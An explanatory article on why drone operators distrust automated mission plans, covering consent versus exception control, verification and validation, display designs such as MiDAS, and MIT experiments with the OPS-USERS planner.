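# Why operators distrust automated drone mission plans, and tools for checking the plans independently

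## What an operator is asked to approve

An automated drone planner is software that turns stated goals and constraints into tasks, routes and timings for one or more aircraft. Armed forces want it mainly so that one person can supervise several drones, whereas a large military drone has usually needed several people. Nobody can steer four aircraft by hand at once, so the software drafts the plan and the person, called the operator in the research literature, approves, changes or stops it.

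Approving a plan is hard because a plan for four aircraft contains more routes, timings and assumptions than anyone can inspect in the minute or so available, and the planner's own score for the plan rests on those same assumptions. Some operators have responded by rejecting good plans and others by accepting bad ones. The two main remedies researchers have tried are showing operators more of the planner's reasoning and checking the plan independently. An independent check is a test that does not rely on the planner's reasoning, data or assumptions.

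### One mission with four drones

In an invented mission, four unarmed drones watch a river valley for three hours at night because a commander wants to know whether trucks are crossing. The valley has two bridges, a wood on the east bank where vehicles could hide, and a small airfield that the drones must avoid. The screens and timings described below come from OPS-USERS, a real research system. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes testing it in simulation with three aircraft, one of them armed, and a boat.

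The operator first states the goals: look at each bridge at least every 20 minutes, search the wood, follow any truck that appears, stay two kilometres from the airfield, and land with fuel in reserve. In OPS-USERS, the operator adds a search task by right-clicking on the map and setting the task's priority and time window. Before the mission, the operator also chooses whether each vehicle spends spare time loitering near its last task or continuing to search.

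The software then divides the work. Some designs do this centrally. For example, *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* describes an agent that breaks the pilot's task into sub-tasks and distributes them to the drones. OPS-USERS runs an auction instead. Each vehicle's computer calculates how much an extra task would add to the score of that vehicle's own plan and sends the figure to its neighbours as a bid. The highest bidder keeps the task, and the bidding repeats until no task is assigned to more than one vehicle. This took less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks. Planners calculate such scores with a formula called the objective function, which might weigh time, risk and targets covered.

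Searching needs an estimate of where undiscovered trucks might be. OPS-USERS divides the map into cells and keeps, for each cell i, a probability p that it contains at least one. When a vehicle has observed a fraction f of the cell, the software lowers the probability:

p_i(t+1) = p_i(t) × (1 − f_i(t))

Between observations, the probability spreads into neighbouring cells at a rate that depends on how fast the mission's planners expect a target to move. A vehicle with time to spare looks four waypoints ahead and takes the path with the highest total probability of revealing something new.

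The operator sees very little of this. The comparison screen shows three shapes: grey for the schedule in force, green for the newest proposal, and blue for an editable working copy. In each shape, a grid in the upper half represents the area that the vehicles will search, and a ladder below it represents the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks that the schedule covers. The shape with the most colour represents the best plan. The designers kept the matching of vehicles to tasks away from the operator, to save attention for larger decisions. An operator who wants one more look at the north bridge drags that task into a triangle marked "assign", and the software tries to fit it in. If there is too little time or fuel, or if the task would displace something more important, the task pops back out. The operator then accepts the proposal, accepts the edited copy, or cancels and keeps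 the old schedule.

Once the drones are flying, their planners rerun every second. The drones may swap tasks among themselves, and they schedule refuelling without human approval. The operator watches the map, identifies what the drones find and answers messages from headquarters.

When a truck appears in the wood, following it takes a drone away from another task, so the plan has to change. If OPS-USERS finds a schedule that it scores 10% higher than the current one, a button turns green and flashes. The software could produce an improved plan about every ten seconds, but for the experiment the researchers limited prompts to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or roughly 20, 13 or 5 decisions in a ten-minute session. In practice, operators had until the next prompt to decide, though there was no countdown, and they also had to attend to the chat window and identify targets in that time.

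"10% better" here means better by the planner's own objective function. If that function rewards area searched but the commander cares mostly about the bridges, a higher-scoring plan can serve the mission worse. This mismatch of goals also came up in the US Navy's Intelligent Autonomy programme.

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, lists the five roles into which the engineer Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's work: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Approval, which is not listed separately, falls somewhere between teaching and monitoring. This is the last point at which a faulty plan has wasted only time.

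### Consent, exception and the "loop"

Under management by consent, the software carries out a plan only if the operator approves it, while under management by exception, it carries out the plan unless the operator stops it. These are levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto the plan.

Management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose a revised plan arrives while the operator is working out whether a shape on the north bridge is a truck or a tractor. Under management by consent, the drones keep to the old schedule and the new task of following the truck waits for approval. Under management by exception, the new plan takes effect, whatever it contains.

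*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an early experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that simulated a strike mission rather than surveillance. Twelve people, most of them military officers or cadets, each supervised four armed drones with one of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the software armed and fired by itself whenever the rules of engagement allowed, unless the operator vetoed the action. Up to 30 seconds beforehand, a box appeared next to the drone's timeline with the target, the action and a countdown. With four drones, two boxes can be open at once, which leaves the operator less than 30 seconds to consider each.

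Management by exception performed best on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. That is the pattern one would fear, but the experiment is weak evidence for comparing management by exception with management by consent. It had only twelve participants across four conditions, and none of the conditions was strictly management by consent, in which software proposes an action and waits for approval. At the three lower levels of automation, operators armed and fired by hand. The veto in management by exception covered only arming and firing, and operators changed the routes themselves in every condition.

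"Human-on-the-loop" should mean the same as the exception regime, in which the system plans and acts while a person supervises and can intervene. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) uses the term in roughly that way and matches it to the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised weapons. The Department of Defense directive that defines this category, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that operators be able to intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. But Cummings and colleagues call their study a human-on-the-loop experiment, even though the operator in OPS-USERS must approve every plan before the vehicles receive it.

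Whether a writer describes the operator as "in" or "on" the loop depends partly on which loop the writer means. In OPS-USERS, the vehicles choose their paths and trade tasks every second without the operator's approval, and the operator only watches this fast loop. The list of tasks changes more slowly, and only with the operator's consent.

Users can also run the same machine with or without requiring an operator's consent. Anduril, an American arms manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can complete a whole mission alone. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on whether to engage.

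Official policy does not settle what "human in the loop" means. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS from before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) found that officials and commentators still cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the four drones over the river.

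### What it means for a plan to be good

Verification establishes that a plan satisfies its specification, the explicit statement of what the plan must achieve and avoid. For the river mission, the specification includes the 20-minute rule, the two-kilometre distance and the fuel reserve. Suppose the third drone leaves the north bridge to refuel at 01:10 and no other drone gets there before 01:36. The plan breaks the 20-minute rule, and anyone with the timetable can prove it. Mitchell and colleagues gave some of their operators a display that made one check of this kind very easy. Each drone had a timeline on which a coloured block marked the permitted time at a target and a small black rectangle marked the expected arrival. A rectangle to the right of the block meant the drone would be late. One condition on one line is easy to check by eye, but a rule that spans four aircraft and their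 fuel stops is hard to check that way. This makes software attractive, such as a model checker, a program that searches a model exhaustively for violations.

Validation establishes that the specification, and so the plan, captures what the commander wants. For example, a plan that sends a drone over each bridge exactly every 20 minutes can pass verification and still give any driver who has heard the drone leave almost 20 minutes to cross unseen. The commander, who wanted to know about trucks, then learns nothing. The model of target movement in OPS-USERS would cause this problem because it treats targets as non-evasive, meaning that they move without regard to what the drones do. That assumption was reasonable in an experiment whose targets followed fixed paths, but it is wrong for smugglers. Somebody who knows the valley has to catch the error, because the written requirements don't cover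 drivers who listen for drones, and checking the plan against them will not reveal it.

Defence documents often use "verification" and "validation" to mean testing a whole system rather than checking a single plan. The Department of Defense directive requires rigorous verification and validation of a weapon's hardware and software, with realistic testing. Such work can establish that a planner generally behaves as its designers intended, but not whether tonight's plan for this river is any good.

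Transparency is how far an interface shows the planner's goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. On the river, a transparent display would show that the new plan drops the northern edge of the wood because two drones need fuel at the same time, and that the fuel estimate is uncertain in tonight's wind. The coloured shapes of OPS-USERS show predictions well but tell the operator almost nothing about reasons. The map did show uncertainty about where targets were, as greyed-out regions, but the planner did not represent uncertainty about the vehicles' own condition or whether they would complete their tasks, so the display could not show it. The directive requires even less when it calls for "transparent feedback on system status", since an operator can know exactly where all four drones are without knowing why they are there.

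Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An operator with calibrated trust might accept the planner's bridge schedule after a glance, because such schedules have always worked, but check its search of the wood much more closely, because the probability map there is mostly guesswork. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of trust between people and autonomous machines, counts approving or rejecting a vehicle's plan as a behaviour that follows from trust. The survey defines an "assurance" as anything about the machine that raises or lowers the user's trust. Verification and transparency both count, and by that definition a reassuring green shape would too, since it can raise trust without improving the plan.

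How much trust an operator needs depends on what could go wrong. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed about 200 hours of tests with a small aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. In their account, crews step in when the trust required exceeds the trust they have. The required trust was low on the ground, rose during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot, and peaked at landing. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two pilots and three engineers, who estimated their own trust afterwards from recordings. Pilots sometimes took over even while taxiing, where the risk was lowest, because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked, although the engineers thought it was performing as it should. An operator who rejects a plan may likewise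 consider the planner reliable but want something different from it.

Over-reliance means accepting machine output that one should reject. On the river, an operator would be over-relying if they approved a plan that crosses the edge of the airfield's two-kilometre circle because the green shape has more colour than the grey one. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Manzey and others in which an automated aid helped people diagnose faults while they handled other tasks. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of the participants followed it.

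Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting output that one should accept. Suppose the new plan turns a drone away from the south bridge with its tank half full. The operator can't distinguish this from a mistake, so they cancel the plan. But vehicles in OPS-USERS may refuel early when that lets them finish more tasks on time, and this drone would have been back before the next visit was due.

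### When refusing is the right decision

An operator can have good reason to refuse a plan, and in those cases training or a friendlier screen is the wrong remedy. The simple arithmetic below, which uses illustrative figures, shows why.

Let a good plan be worth 10 points to the mission and let a bad one cost 40. A plan that the operator makes by hand is worth 6. Of the automated plans 90% are good, and the operator cannot tell which. Approving them unseen yields, on average,

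0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.

Planning by hand yields 6 points. An operator who hasn't checked the automated plan should refuse it, even though nine plans in ten are good. Refusing a good plan gives up 4 points, the gap between 10 and 6, while approving a bad one yields 46 points less than planning by hand. Approving without checking is therefore better only if more than 92% of plans are good.

An operator seldom knows how often the planner is right. If it were right 95% of the time, approving its plans without checking them would yield an average of 7.5 points per plan. An operator who believed the figure was 90% would lose 1.5 points with each refusal, a loss that a well-calibrated estimate would prevent.

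The 6 points for a manual plan also depend on having time to make one. Cummings and colleagues note that computers solve in seconds allocation problems that take people minutes or hours. An operator may have those minutes before take-off, but when the button flashes for the third time in two minutes, the alternative to the new plan is the old one, which doesn't account for the truck in the wood. If the old plan is worth only 3 points, approving the new one unseen becomes the better bet. Whether consent or exception is safer depends on the same comparison, because an operator too busy to look gets the old plan under consent and the unseen new one under exception.

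In the next case, the operator has a check that catches 80% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. A manual plan worth 6 points replaces each plan the check rejects. The table compares this check with a weaker one that catches only 20% of bad plans.

| Outcome | Points | Check catches 80% | Check catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan approved | 10 | 85.5% of plans: 8.55 | 85.5% of plans: 8.55 |
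| Good plan rejected, manual plan used | 6 | 4.5%: 0.27 | 4.5%: 0.27 |
| Bad plan rejected, manual plan used | 6 | 8%: 0.48 | 2%: 0.12 |
| Bad plan approved | −40 | 2%: −0.80 | 8%: −3.20 |
| Average yield | | 8.50 | 5.74 |

With the better check, the yield is 8.5 points per plan, compared with 6 for manual planning. The check is worth using only if the time and attention it takes reduce that yield by less than 2.5 points. With the other figures unchanged, a check must catch about 26% of bad plans to match manual planning.

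Even a carefully designed check can fall below that mark if it shares the planner's mistaken assumptions. Suppose the checking software simulates the river plan using the planner's own probability map and the same non-evasive trucks. It will find drones that run out of fuel, but it will pass every plan that fails because drivers wait under the trees until the engine noise fades. If the check catches only 20% of bad plans, the yield is about 5.7, and the operator does better to refuse even the plans that pass. Of those plans, 91.4% are good, compared with 97.7% for the better check, and approval only becomes the better choice at 92%. Errors shared by planner and checker are also a concern when language models write the missions.

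## The US Navy's Intelligent Autonomy programme

In the mid-2000s, the US Navy's Intelligent Autonomy programme aimed to let operators at one control station manage five to ten unmanned vehicles of several types, including aircraft, boats and submersibles. Marc Steinberg of the Naval Air Warfare Center summarised the work in an undated abstract from around the 2007 fiscal year. In one demonstration, Draper Laboratory simulated a mission with four underwater vehicles and two aircraft. As in OPS-USERS, the operator stated goals, and the software assigned the tasks and planned the routes.

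Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006) reported in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* that subject-matter experts with operational experience "sometimes question" the software's plans and the behaviour of the vehicles. The experts also had trouble stating a mission's parameters in the form the software required and understanding how and why it arrived at its plans.

Linegang and colleagues, of the company Aptima and the University of Iowa, took these observations from "Multi-UxV Operator Interface: Lessons Learned and Research Gaps", a presentation that Billman, Cristina, Balmer and Warner gave at a programme review on 17 August 2005. The slides do not appear to be public. Linegang and colleagues give no figures from them, so it is unclear how many experts questioned plans, how often, or whether the plans were good. Steinberg mentions a Navy evaluation of the software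 with seven operators and a set of 20 measures of how well people and software performed together, but gives no results. Billman and Steinberg spoke about such measures in August 2007, according to the programme of NIST's *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems Workshop* (2007).

Questioning a plan is a weaker response than refusing it. An expert who asks why a drone is taking a longer route may approve the plan after hearing the reason, and anyone with the power to approve plans ought to ask such questions. Neither Linegang and colleagues nor Steinberg describes anyone refusing to approve a plan.

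Later defence documents treat distrust as a general problem, but they do not count refusals either. The Pentagon's *Autonomy PSC Roadmap* (2011) lists operators' trust in autonomy being "too low or too high" as one of the problems. NRAC (2012), the Navy's research advisory committee, called building users' trust critical to getting autonomous systems adopted. According to Cook and Smallman's *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (2013), the Defense Science Board found in 2012 that the military was underusing proven automation, including mission-planning software. But underuse can also mean that nobody installed the software or trained people to use it. The Navy programme is therefore evidence that experienced people found automated plans hard to understand, but it does not show how often anyone turned down a good one.

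### Three sets of goals

Linegang and colleagues explain the problem using a model from control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves by feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares the set temperature with the measured temperature. The difference is the error, and the heating runs until the error disappears.

In the model, the operator enters goals and constraints, and the planner turns them into actions for the vehicles. The operator can then review, approve or override those actions. If the operator does not intervene, the vehicles carry them out. Both the operator and the software then monitor the mission for errors that would call for a change of plan.

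The two measure error against different lists of goals. Both lists contain the explicit goals, which the operator entered, such as identifying threats in a region. The operator's list also contains implicit goals, which nobody entered, such as not alerting the enemy. The planner's list contains pre-programmed goals, which its designers built in, such as using as little fuel as possible. Linegang and colleagues describe this in words and a diagram, but it can also be written as two simplified sums:

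operator's error = shortfall on explicit goals + shortfall on implicit goals

planner's error = shortfall on explicit goals + shortfall on pre-programmed goals

The shortfall on explicit goals is the same in both sums, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Any disagreement about the plan then comes from goals that the operator never entered. Rereading the instructions will not reveal the cause, because they contain only goals that the operator and planner share. Sometimes the other goals also match. For example, an operator who is already worried about fuel will not object to a planner that saves it.

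In a hypothetical surveillance mission on a defended coast, a drone from a ship must photograph five sites by 05:00 and stay out of range of a missile battery. It carries 60 kg of fuel and must land with at least 10 kg. The operator enters all of this but does not mention the coastal radar, because a naval officer takes it for granted that a reconnaissance drone should stay hidden. The planner finds two possible routes.

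| | Direct route | Outer route |
|---|---|---|
| Sites photographed by 05:00 | 5 | 5 |
| Minutes in missile range | 0 | 0 |
| Minutes in radar coverage | 12 | 0 |
| Fuel used | 28 kg | 38 kg |
| Fuel left at landing | 32 kg | 22 kg |

Both routes meet every explicit goal. The planner selects the direct route because it saves 10 kg of fuel, but the operator sees that the enemy could discover the drone during 12 minutes of that route. The direct route therefore passes verification but fails validation.

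Linegang and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow as the mission proceeds. Suppose a headwind raises the drone's fuel consumption. The planner cuts a corner off the route, which saves 3 kg of fuel but adds eight minutes of radar coverage. This change reduces the planner's error but increases the operator's.

The operator can add the radar coverage as a constraint, and the planner will then select the outer route. This works if the operator notices the omission in time and can express it in the form the software requires, which the Navy's experts found difficult. The constraint can also cause a new disagreement later. Linegang and colleagues point out that an operator may rule out both detection and physical danger at first, but become much more willing to risk detection as the mission develops. If the fifth site is visible only from inside radar coverage, the operator might well accept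 two minutes of exposure to get the photograph. A planner that treats the constraint as absolute will drop the site, and the operator will again wonder why.

The model explains the experts' trouble with stating parameters less well, because it assumes that the software interprets explicit goals as the operator intended. That assumption fails if, for example, an operator types "3" to mean third in order of importance and the software treats 3 as the lowest priority. The two shortfalls then no longer cancel, and the operator should check the instructions.

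### The MiDAS display

Designers commonly begin by asking experienced users what they need to see. Linegang and colleagues argue that designing an automated planner's display this way would probably make the mismatch worse. Experts ask for information about their own task, so the display would emphasise explicit goals and perhaps some implicit ones. It would give even less prominence to the planner's pre-programmed goals, which people already tend to overlook. In the coastal mission, such a display would show the five sites, the missile range and the radar coverage. The operator would see the 12 minutes of exposure but not the 10 kg of fuel, so the direct route would look like a mistake.

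But the direct route is a bad plan for this commander, and a screen that makes the exposure obvious helps the operator reject it. The expert-led display does harm when the planner has a hidden goal that the commander would share, such as saving fuel for the drone's second task that night. The operator then rejects a good plan for lack of a reason that the software could have supplied. Linegang and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of display, so their prediction that one of them would widen the gap is untested.

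In *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, Kilgore and Voshell (2014) present their own design, MiDAS (Mission Displays for Autonomous Systems), a prototype for planning surveillance of coastal waters with mixed groups of unmanned vehicles. It follows an approach called ecological interface design, in which designers analyse the work's purposes and physical limits and make these visible whether or not users think to ask for them. They report that early applications of the approach were in nuclear power and petrochemical refining.

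The analysis produces an abstraction hierarchy, a diagram with a system's purposes at the top, its physical parts at the bottom, and links showing which parts serve which purposes. Linegang and colleagues put three purposes at the top: collecting intelligence, keeping the vehicles from harm and maintaining secrecy. Concrete facts, such as the vehicles' endurance, are near the bottom. The purposes conflict because collecting intelligence usually means sending vehicles towards the enemy, while safety and secrecy favour keeping them back.

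On the MiDAS map, two coloured boundaries represent the purposes that constrain the vehicles. The blue boundary marks where the enemy could detect a vehicle. It combines the positions and lines of sight of enemy sensors with the available light, the weather and physical barriers. The red boundary marks where the mission could lose a vehicle to enemy weapons, bad weather or lack of fuel. On the coast, the direct route would cross the blue boundary but not the red one, and the outer route would cross neither.

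An operator can break a boundary into its components to see what caused it. In the published example, the red boundary separates into several enemy threat zones in the centre of the map, a patch of bad weather at the bottom left, and the limits of the vehicles' range along two edges. Linegang and colleagues suggest that further layers might let the operator judge how dangerous a threat is and adjust the planner's sensitivity to it, as operators in later MIT experiments could change a planner's weights.

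MiDAS would show the operator on the coast what was wrong with the direct route, but it might not show why the planner chose it. The red boundary marks where a vehicle risks running out of fuel, and the outer route stays well clear of that, with 22 kg left in the tank. The planner chose the direct route because its objective function rewards saving fuel even when there is plenty. The software's designers chose that reward, and an analysis of ships, weather and radar will not reveal it. Linegang and colleagues expected a display based on the complete hierarchy to make operators aware of the goals influencing the planner, but it can only do so for goals in the hierarchy.

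### How experts received it

Linegang and colleagues showed the display concepts to several groups of experts. Some features drew substantial criticism from one group and high praise from another. Experts who knew the programme's planning software were generally positive, although they pointed out notable problems with the interface. Experts who knew it less well noticed the same problems and also criticised some of the underlying ideas, such as grouping information from traditionally different categories.

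The paper reports no other evaluation. It does not give the number of experts or describe any test in which they used the prototype to judge plans. It provides no evidence on whether MiDAS would help an operator approve more good plans or stop more bad ones.

The researchers used their model to interpret the conflicting reactions. It predicts that experts will judge features that represent pre-programmed goals more harshly than features that represent explicit goals. Linegang and colleagues therefore planned to fix usability problems while "withholding judgment" on features designed for the operator's new role.

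This makes some criticism very easy to explain away. The designers can justify keeping a feature that represents the planner's goals if experts like it, but also if experts dislike it, because the model predicted the dislike. Neither reaction would show them that the feature was a mistake.

The objection to grouping also fits the prediction only loosely. The experts may have had the red boundary in mind, which merges weather, fuel limits and enemy weapons. Human planners worry about all of these without prompting from software. An operator has good reason to keep them separate, because a storm may pass in an hour but a missile battery probably won't. Operators can break the boundary into its components, which partly addresses the complaint but adds a step.

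The difference between the groups does not settle the matter either. Experts who knew the software may have liked MiDAS because they understood what the planner needed, as the model implies. They may also have been involved in the programme and wanted it to succeed, or have become used to how it divided up a mission.

Cook and Smallman's work gives some independent support for discounting what experts say about displays. In 2012 they interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned vehicles about their tasks and information needs, which experts know from experience. They deliberately did not ask which display designs the specialists preferred, because their earlier research had shown the limits of experts' intuitions about displays. The same distinction helps in weighing the MiDAS feedback, where an expert's dislike of a colour scheme or layout may be a poor guide to how well it works. An objection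 that storms and missiles do not belong in one category deserves more weight because it draws on knowledge of how missions go.

Linegang and colleagues could have tested their interpretation properly by having an outsider sort the features of MiDAS by the type of goal each represents before any expert saw them. Experts from both groups would then have rated the features and used the display to judge a mixture of good and faulty plans. The model would have gained support if the experts disliked the features tied to pre-programmed goals but made better decisions with them. If those features led them to approve faulty plans, the critics would have been right.

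### Later displays and interviews

Steinberg lists two research contracts on understanding and assessing mission plans. Aptima held one with the University of Iowa, and Charles River Analytics held the other with MIT. Kilgore and Voshell, of Charles River Analytics, later published ecological displays for the same kind of operator, again with Navy funding.

In one of Kilgore and Voshell's examples, a planner sends a distant vehicle to a target when others are much closer. This looks absurd on a map, because the map does not show that the distant vehicle is faster or carries a better sensor for the job. On a conventional display, the operator has to click on each vehicle, read its speed and equipment in a pop-up window, and remember the figures while opening the next. Kilgore and Voshell instead vary the size of each vehicle's icon with the time it needs to reach the target, and the icon's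 opacity with how well its sensor suits the task, so that the operator can see the best candidates at a glance.

Their criticism of clicking through details applies only partly to MiDAS. An operator who breaks the red boundary into components sees them together on one map. The pop-up windows appear one at a time, so the operator has to compare vehicles from memory. But a MiDAS user who had to open several layers for each threat would have the same difficulty.

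The icons are also limited because they show only the factors the designers chose. If the planner passes over the largest and most solid icon to save fuel, the operator can see that something other than speed and sensors determined the choice, but not what it was.

Another of Kilgore and Voshell's displays would help with the fuel problem on the coastal mission. A row of squares represents the tank, with shading for the fuel that each leg of the flight will use and a red line for the required reserve. When the operator considers an extra task, more squares fill in, and any that cut into the reserve turn red. If the operator then changes the altitude or speed of a leg, the squares change too. For the coastal mission, the display would show that the outer route leaves 22 kg of fuel, when the required reserve is 10 kg. The operator still might not know that the planner was saving fuel unnecessarily,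 but would know that the longer route was safe to fly.

A companion display shows how an extra task affects the timing of the whole team's work. Giving the task to one vehicle delays its main job but keeps it within the permitted time, whereas giving it to another pushes the main job outside its time limit and disrupts a third vehicle that has to act in coordination. This display is more relevant to an approver's decision than one showing a single vehicle's condition, because it shows what the mission could lose from a proposed change.

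Kilgore and Voshell reported no measurements of whether operators made better decisions with these displays, and formal evaluation was still under way when they published. *Displaying Information To Support Transparency For Autonomous Platforms* describes displays for two later transparency experiments, whose designers also drew on ecological interface design.

In *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management*, Voshell, Tittle and Roth (2016) describe what an adequate evaluation would include, though they gave no data either. They would first test usability, then whether a display contains enough information to support good decisions, and finally how well people and automation together achieve the mission's objectives when experimenters introduce complications. They would also ask whether simplifying the display has made it harder to understand what is really happening.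 That is a fair question for MiDAS, whose two boundaries simplify a great deal. The feedback on MiDAS covered usability and opinions about how useful the information was, but did not measure results.

Cook and Smallman's interviews came closer to operators' daily work, but they focused on monitoring missions and detecting problems and did not cover planning. Of the 27 specialists, 22 had operated vehicles, 19 had operated sensors and 11 had commanded missions; some had done more than one of these jobs. Their aircraft ranged from small drones to the Predator and the Reaper.

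Thirteen operators, all from one commercial drone company, sorted tasks on a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous, first for current systems and then for systems about 20 years ahead. They classed the great majority of current tasks as fully human. For the future systems, they wanted automation to do much more to detect and assess problems, but they expected people to stay more involved in choosing courses of action, especially as the stakes rose. This suggests operators would want to keep a say in plans even when they welcome automation elsewhere. However, they were judging imagined systems, and Cook and Smallman acknowledge that current operators have little experience of using and trusting automation.

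Eight Air Force trainers discussed what a supervisor would need to know when software detects a problem. They wanted to see the problem's general type and severity immediately, but were willing to look up details such as its exact duration when needed. Their preference supports using a layered display like MiDAS, at least for monitoring.

The interviews also showed how much effort operators put into coping with the systems they already had. "It feels like 90% of our training involves developing and teaching work-arounds," one specialist said. Some operators wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers so that they could see whether a reading had changed.

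One case from the Reaper closely resembles the conflict that Linegang and colleagues describe. Pilots receive an alert when the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the cause is a "speed preference mode", in which the aircraft temporarily disregards altitude and later corrects itself. The pilot doesn't need to intervene, because what looks like an error results from a priority built into the aircraft's software. In other cases, the speed lever in the control station is not fully forward, and the deviation will not correct itself, so the pilot has to act. The alert is the same for both, and the pilot has to look through several other displays to find the cause. If it is usually speed preference mode, pilots could easily learn to ignore the alert, even when they need to act.

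## MIT experiments on accepting and steering schedules

The Navy's experts had trouble stating what they wanted from a planner and understanding what it produced. MIT researchers, funded by the Office of Naval Research, ran experiments with OPS-USERS, the system from the river example. They let operators question a schedule and, in a later experiment, change the goals behind it, then measured how the missions went.

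In the MIT missions, two aircraft and a boat searched for moving targets while a third aircraft carried the weapons. Only the operator could classify targets as hostile, friendly or unknown and approve missile launches. Operators could add search tasks but could not send a particular vehicle anywhere. The researchers measured the area searched, the share of targets found, the share of time the vehicles kept track of known targets, and the number of hostile targets destroyed.

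### What-if queries

A graph beside the map plots the planner's score for the current schedule against its predicted score for the newest proposal. The graph shows the operator that the proposal scores higher, but not why. To find out more, the operator can drag a task into the triangle on the comparison screen. The researchers call this a "what if" query, and a copy of the planner at the ground station computes the answer.

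On the river mission, an operator might drag in an extra look at the north bridge and see the lowest rung of the blue ladder lose some of its colour, meaning the extra look would displace some low-priority tasks. After a few queries like this, the operator knows roughly which tasks compete and how much slack the schedule has, which they couldn't learn from a yes-or-no choice alone.

What-if queries are a good way to explore a plan, but they don't check it independently, because every answer depends on the same fuel figures, probability map and assumptions about moving targets as the original proposal. If the software overestimates how much fuel a drone burns in a headwind, for example, it will reject a visit to the bridge that the drone could easily make, however often the operator asks.

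The vehicles also may not do exactly what the query shows, because the ground station only predicts their bids for the tasks, and the vehicles then hold their own auction.

### How often to interrupt the operator

A planner that keeps proposing new schedules could take up all of an operator's time. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) compared prompting operators every 30, 45 and 120 seconds. Thirty-one people trained for about half an hour and then ran three ten-minute missions. Rapid replanning could overload operators and so lower the whole system's performance.

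Operators who performed poorly also tended to have negative attitudes to drones in general and to disagree with the software about when to consider a new schedule. In their paper on human guidance, Cummings and colleagues statistically analysed participants' behaviour in the same experiment and identified nine "consenters", who opened the comparison screen when prompted, as instructed. The other 22 largely ignored the prompts or followed only some, and they performed significantly worse.

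Consenting here meant agreeing to look at a new schedule, not to carry it out. The nine consenters changed about 30% of the schedules the planner proposed. The result therefore does not show that people who accept a planner's schedules do better than people who refuse them.

Cummings and colleagues describe a harmful pattern in which operators ignored the prompts and imposed rapid replans of their own. This added to the operators' workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. The less successful operators were therefore not necessarily too passive. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) reports that operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds between replans.

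Participants chose how to respond to the prompts, so the experiment cannot establish that ignoring them caused the poor results. The consenters played more video games than average, and gaming might make people quicker with the interface and more willing to follow its prompts. Poor results could also have led people to ignore the prompts, since someone whose mission is going badly has a reason to stop consulting the planner. About 35% of participants found the planner frustrating.

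None of the consenters had military experience, and participants who did have it tended to view unmanned vehicles negatively. That should worry a navy, because the people most like its future operators were missing from the best-performing group. *Erratum* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), a two-page correction in the journal's next issue, is also worth consulting for the study's detailed figures.

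Clare, Maere and Cummings then gave operators control over the prompts. Twenty-nine people, about a third of them with military experience, each ran three 15-minute missions. The prompts again started at intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but operators could turn a dial to any interval from one second to six minutes, or switch the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions. Only four missions ended with the prompts off, so even operators who found the planner annoying seldom wanted to stop its prompts altogether.

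Operators seemed to have no settled preference for how often to review the plan, and the interval they used depended on where the designer first set the dial. The median of their average intervals was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30, 45 seconds when it started at 45, and about 93 seconds when it started at 120. Missions that began with faster prompting also went significantly worse, although operators kept their own workload moderate.

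### Where human guidance helped

To find out what a person adds to the planner, Cummings and colleagues compared the nine consenters with a "perfectly obedient" operator, one person who ran 27 missions, opened the comparison screen at every prompt and accepted every schedule unchanged. This operator added search tasks only when instructed to, so these missions were a fair approximation of the planner working alone.

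The consenters found more targets at every rate of prompting, by margins of more than 20% and up to 50%. They also searched up to 30% more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but the difference in area was not statistically significant at 120 seconds.

Human guidance made no measurable difference to tracking or to the number of hostile targets destroyed. Tracking requires quickly calculating the positions and likely paths of several targets and vehicles at once, which computers do faster than people. The software also tracked targets between 79% and 99% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

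Searching suits people better because the planner looks only four waypoints ahead. Calculation grows exponentially with path length, so the planner finds a good route through the nearby area but may neglect a distant corner. A person can spot that corner on the map and add a search task there. Cummings and colleagues also say people are better at judging when to revisit an area the vehicles have already searched.

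The consenters could change schedules and also add their own search tasks, while the obedient operator did neither. The added tasks may have produced much of the 50% gain, so not all of it can safely be attributed to people's judgement of the planner's schedules. A third set of missions, in which operators added search tasks but accepted every schedule, would have separated the two effects.

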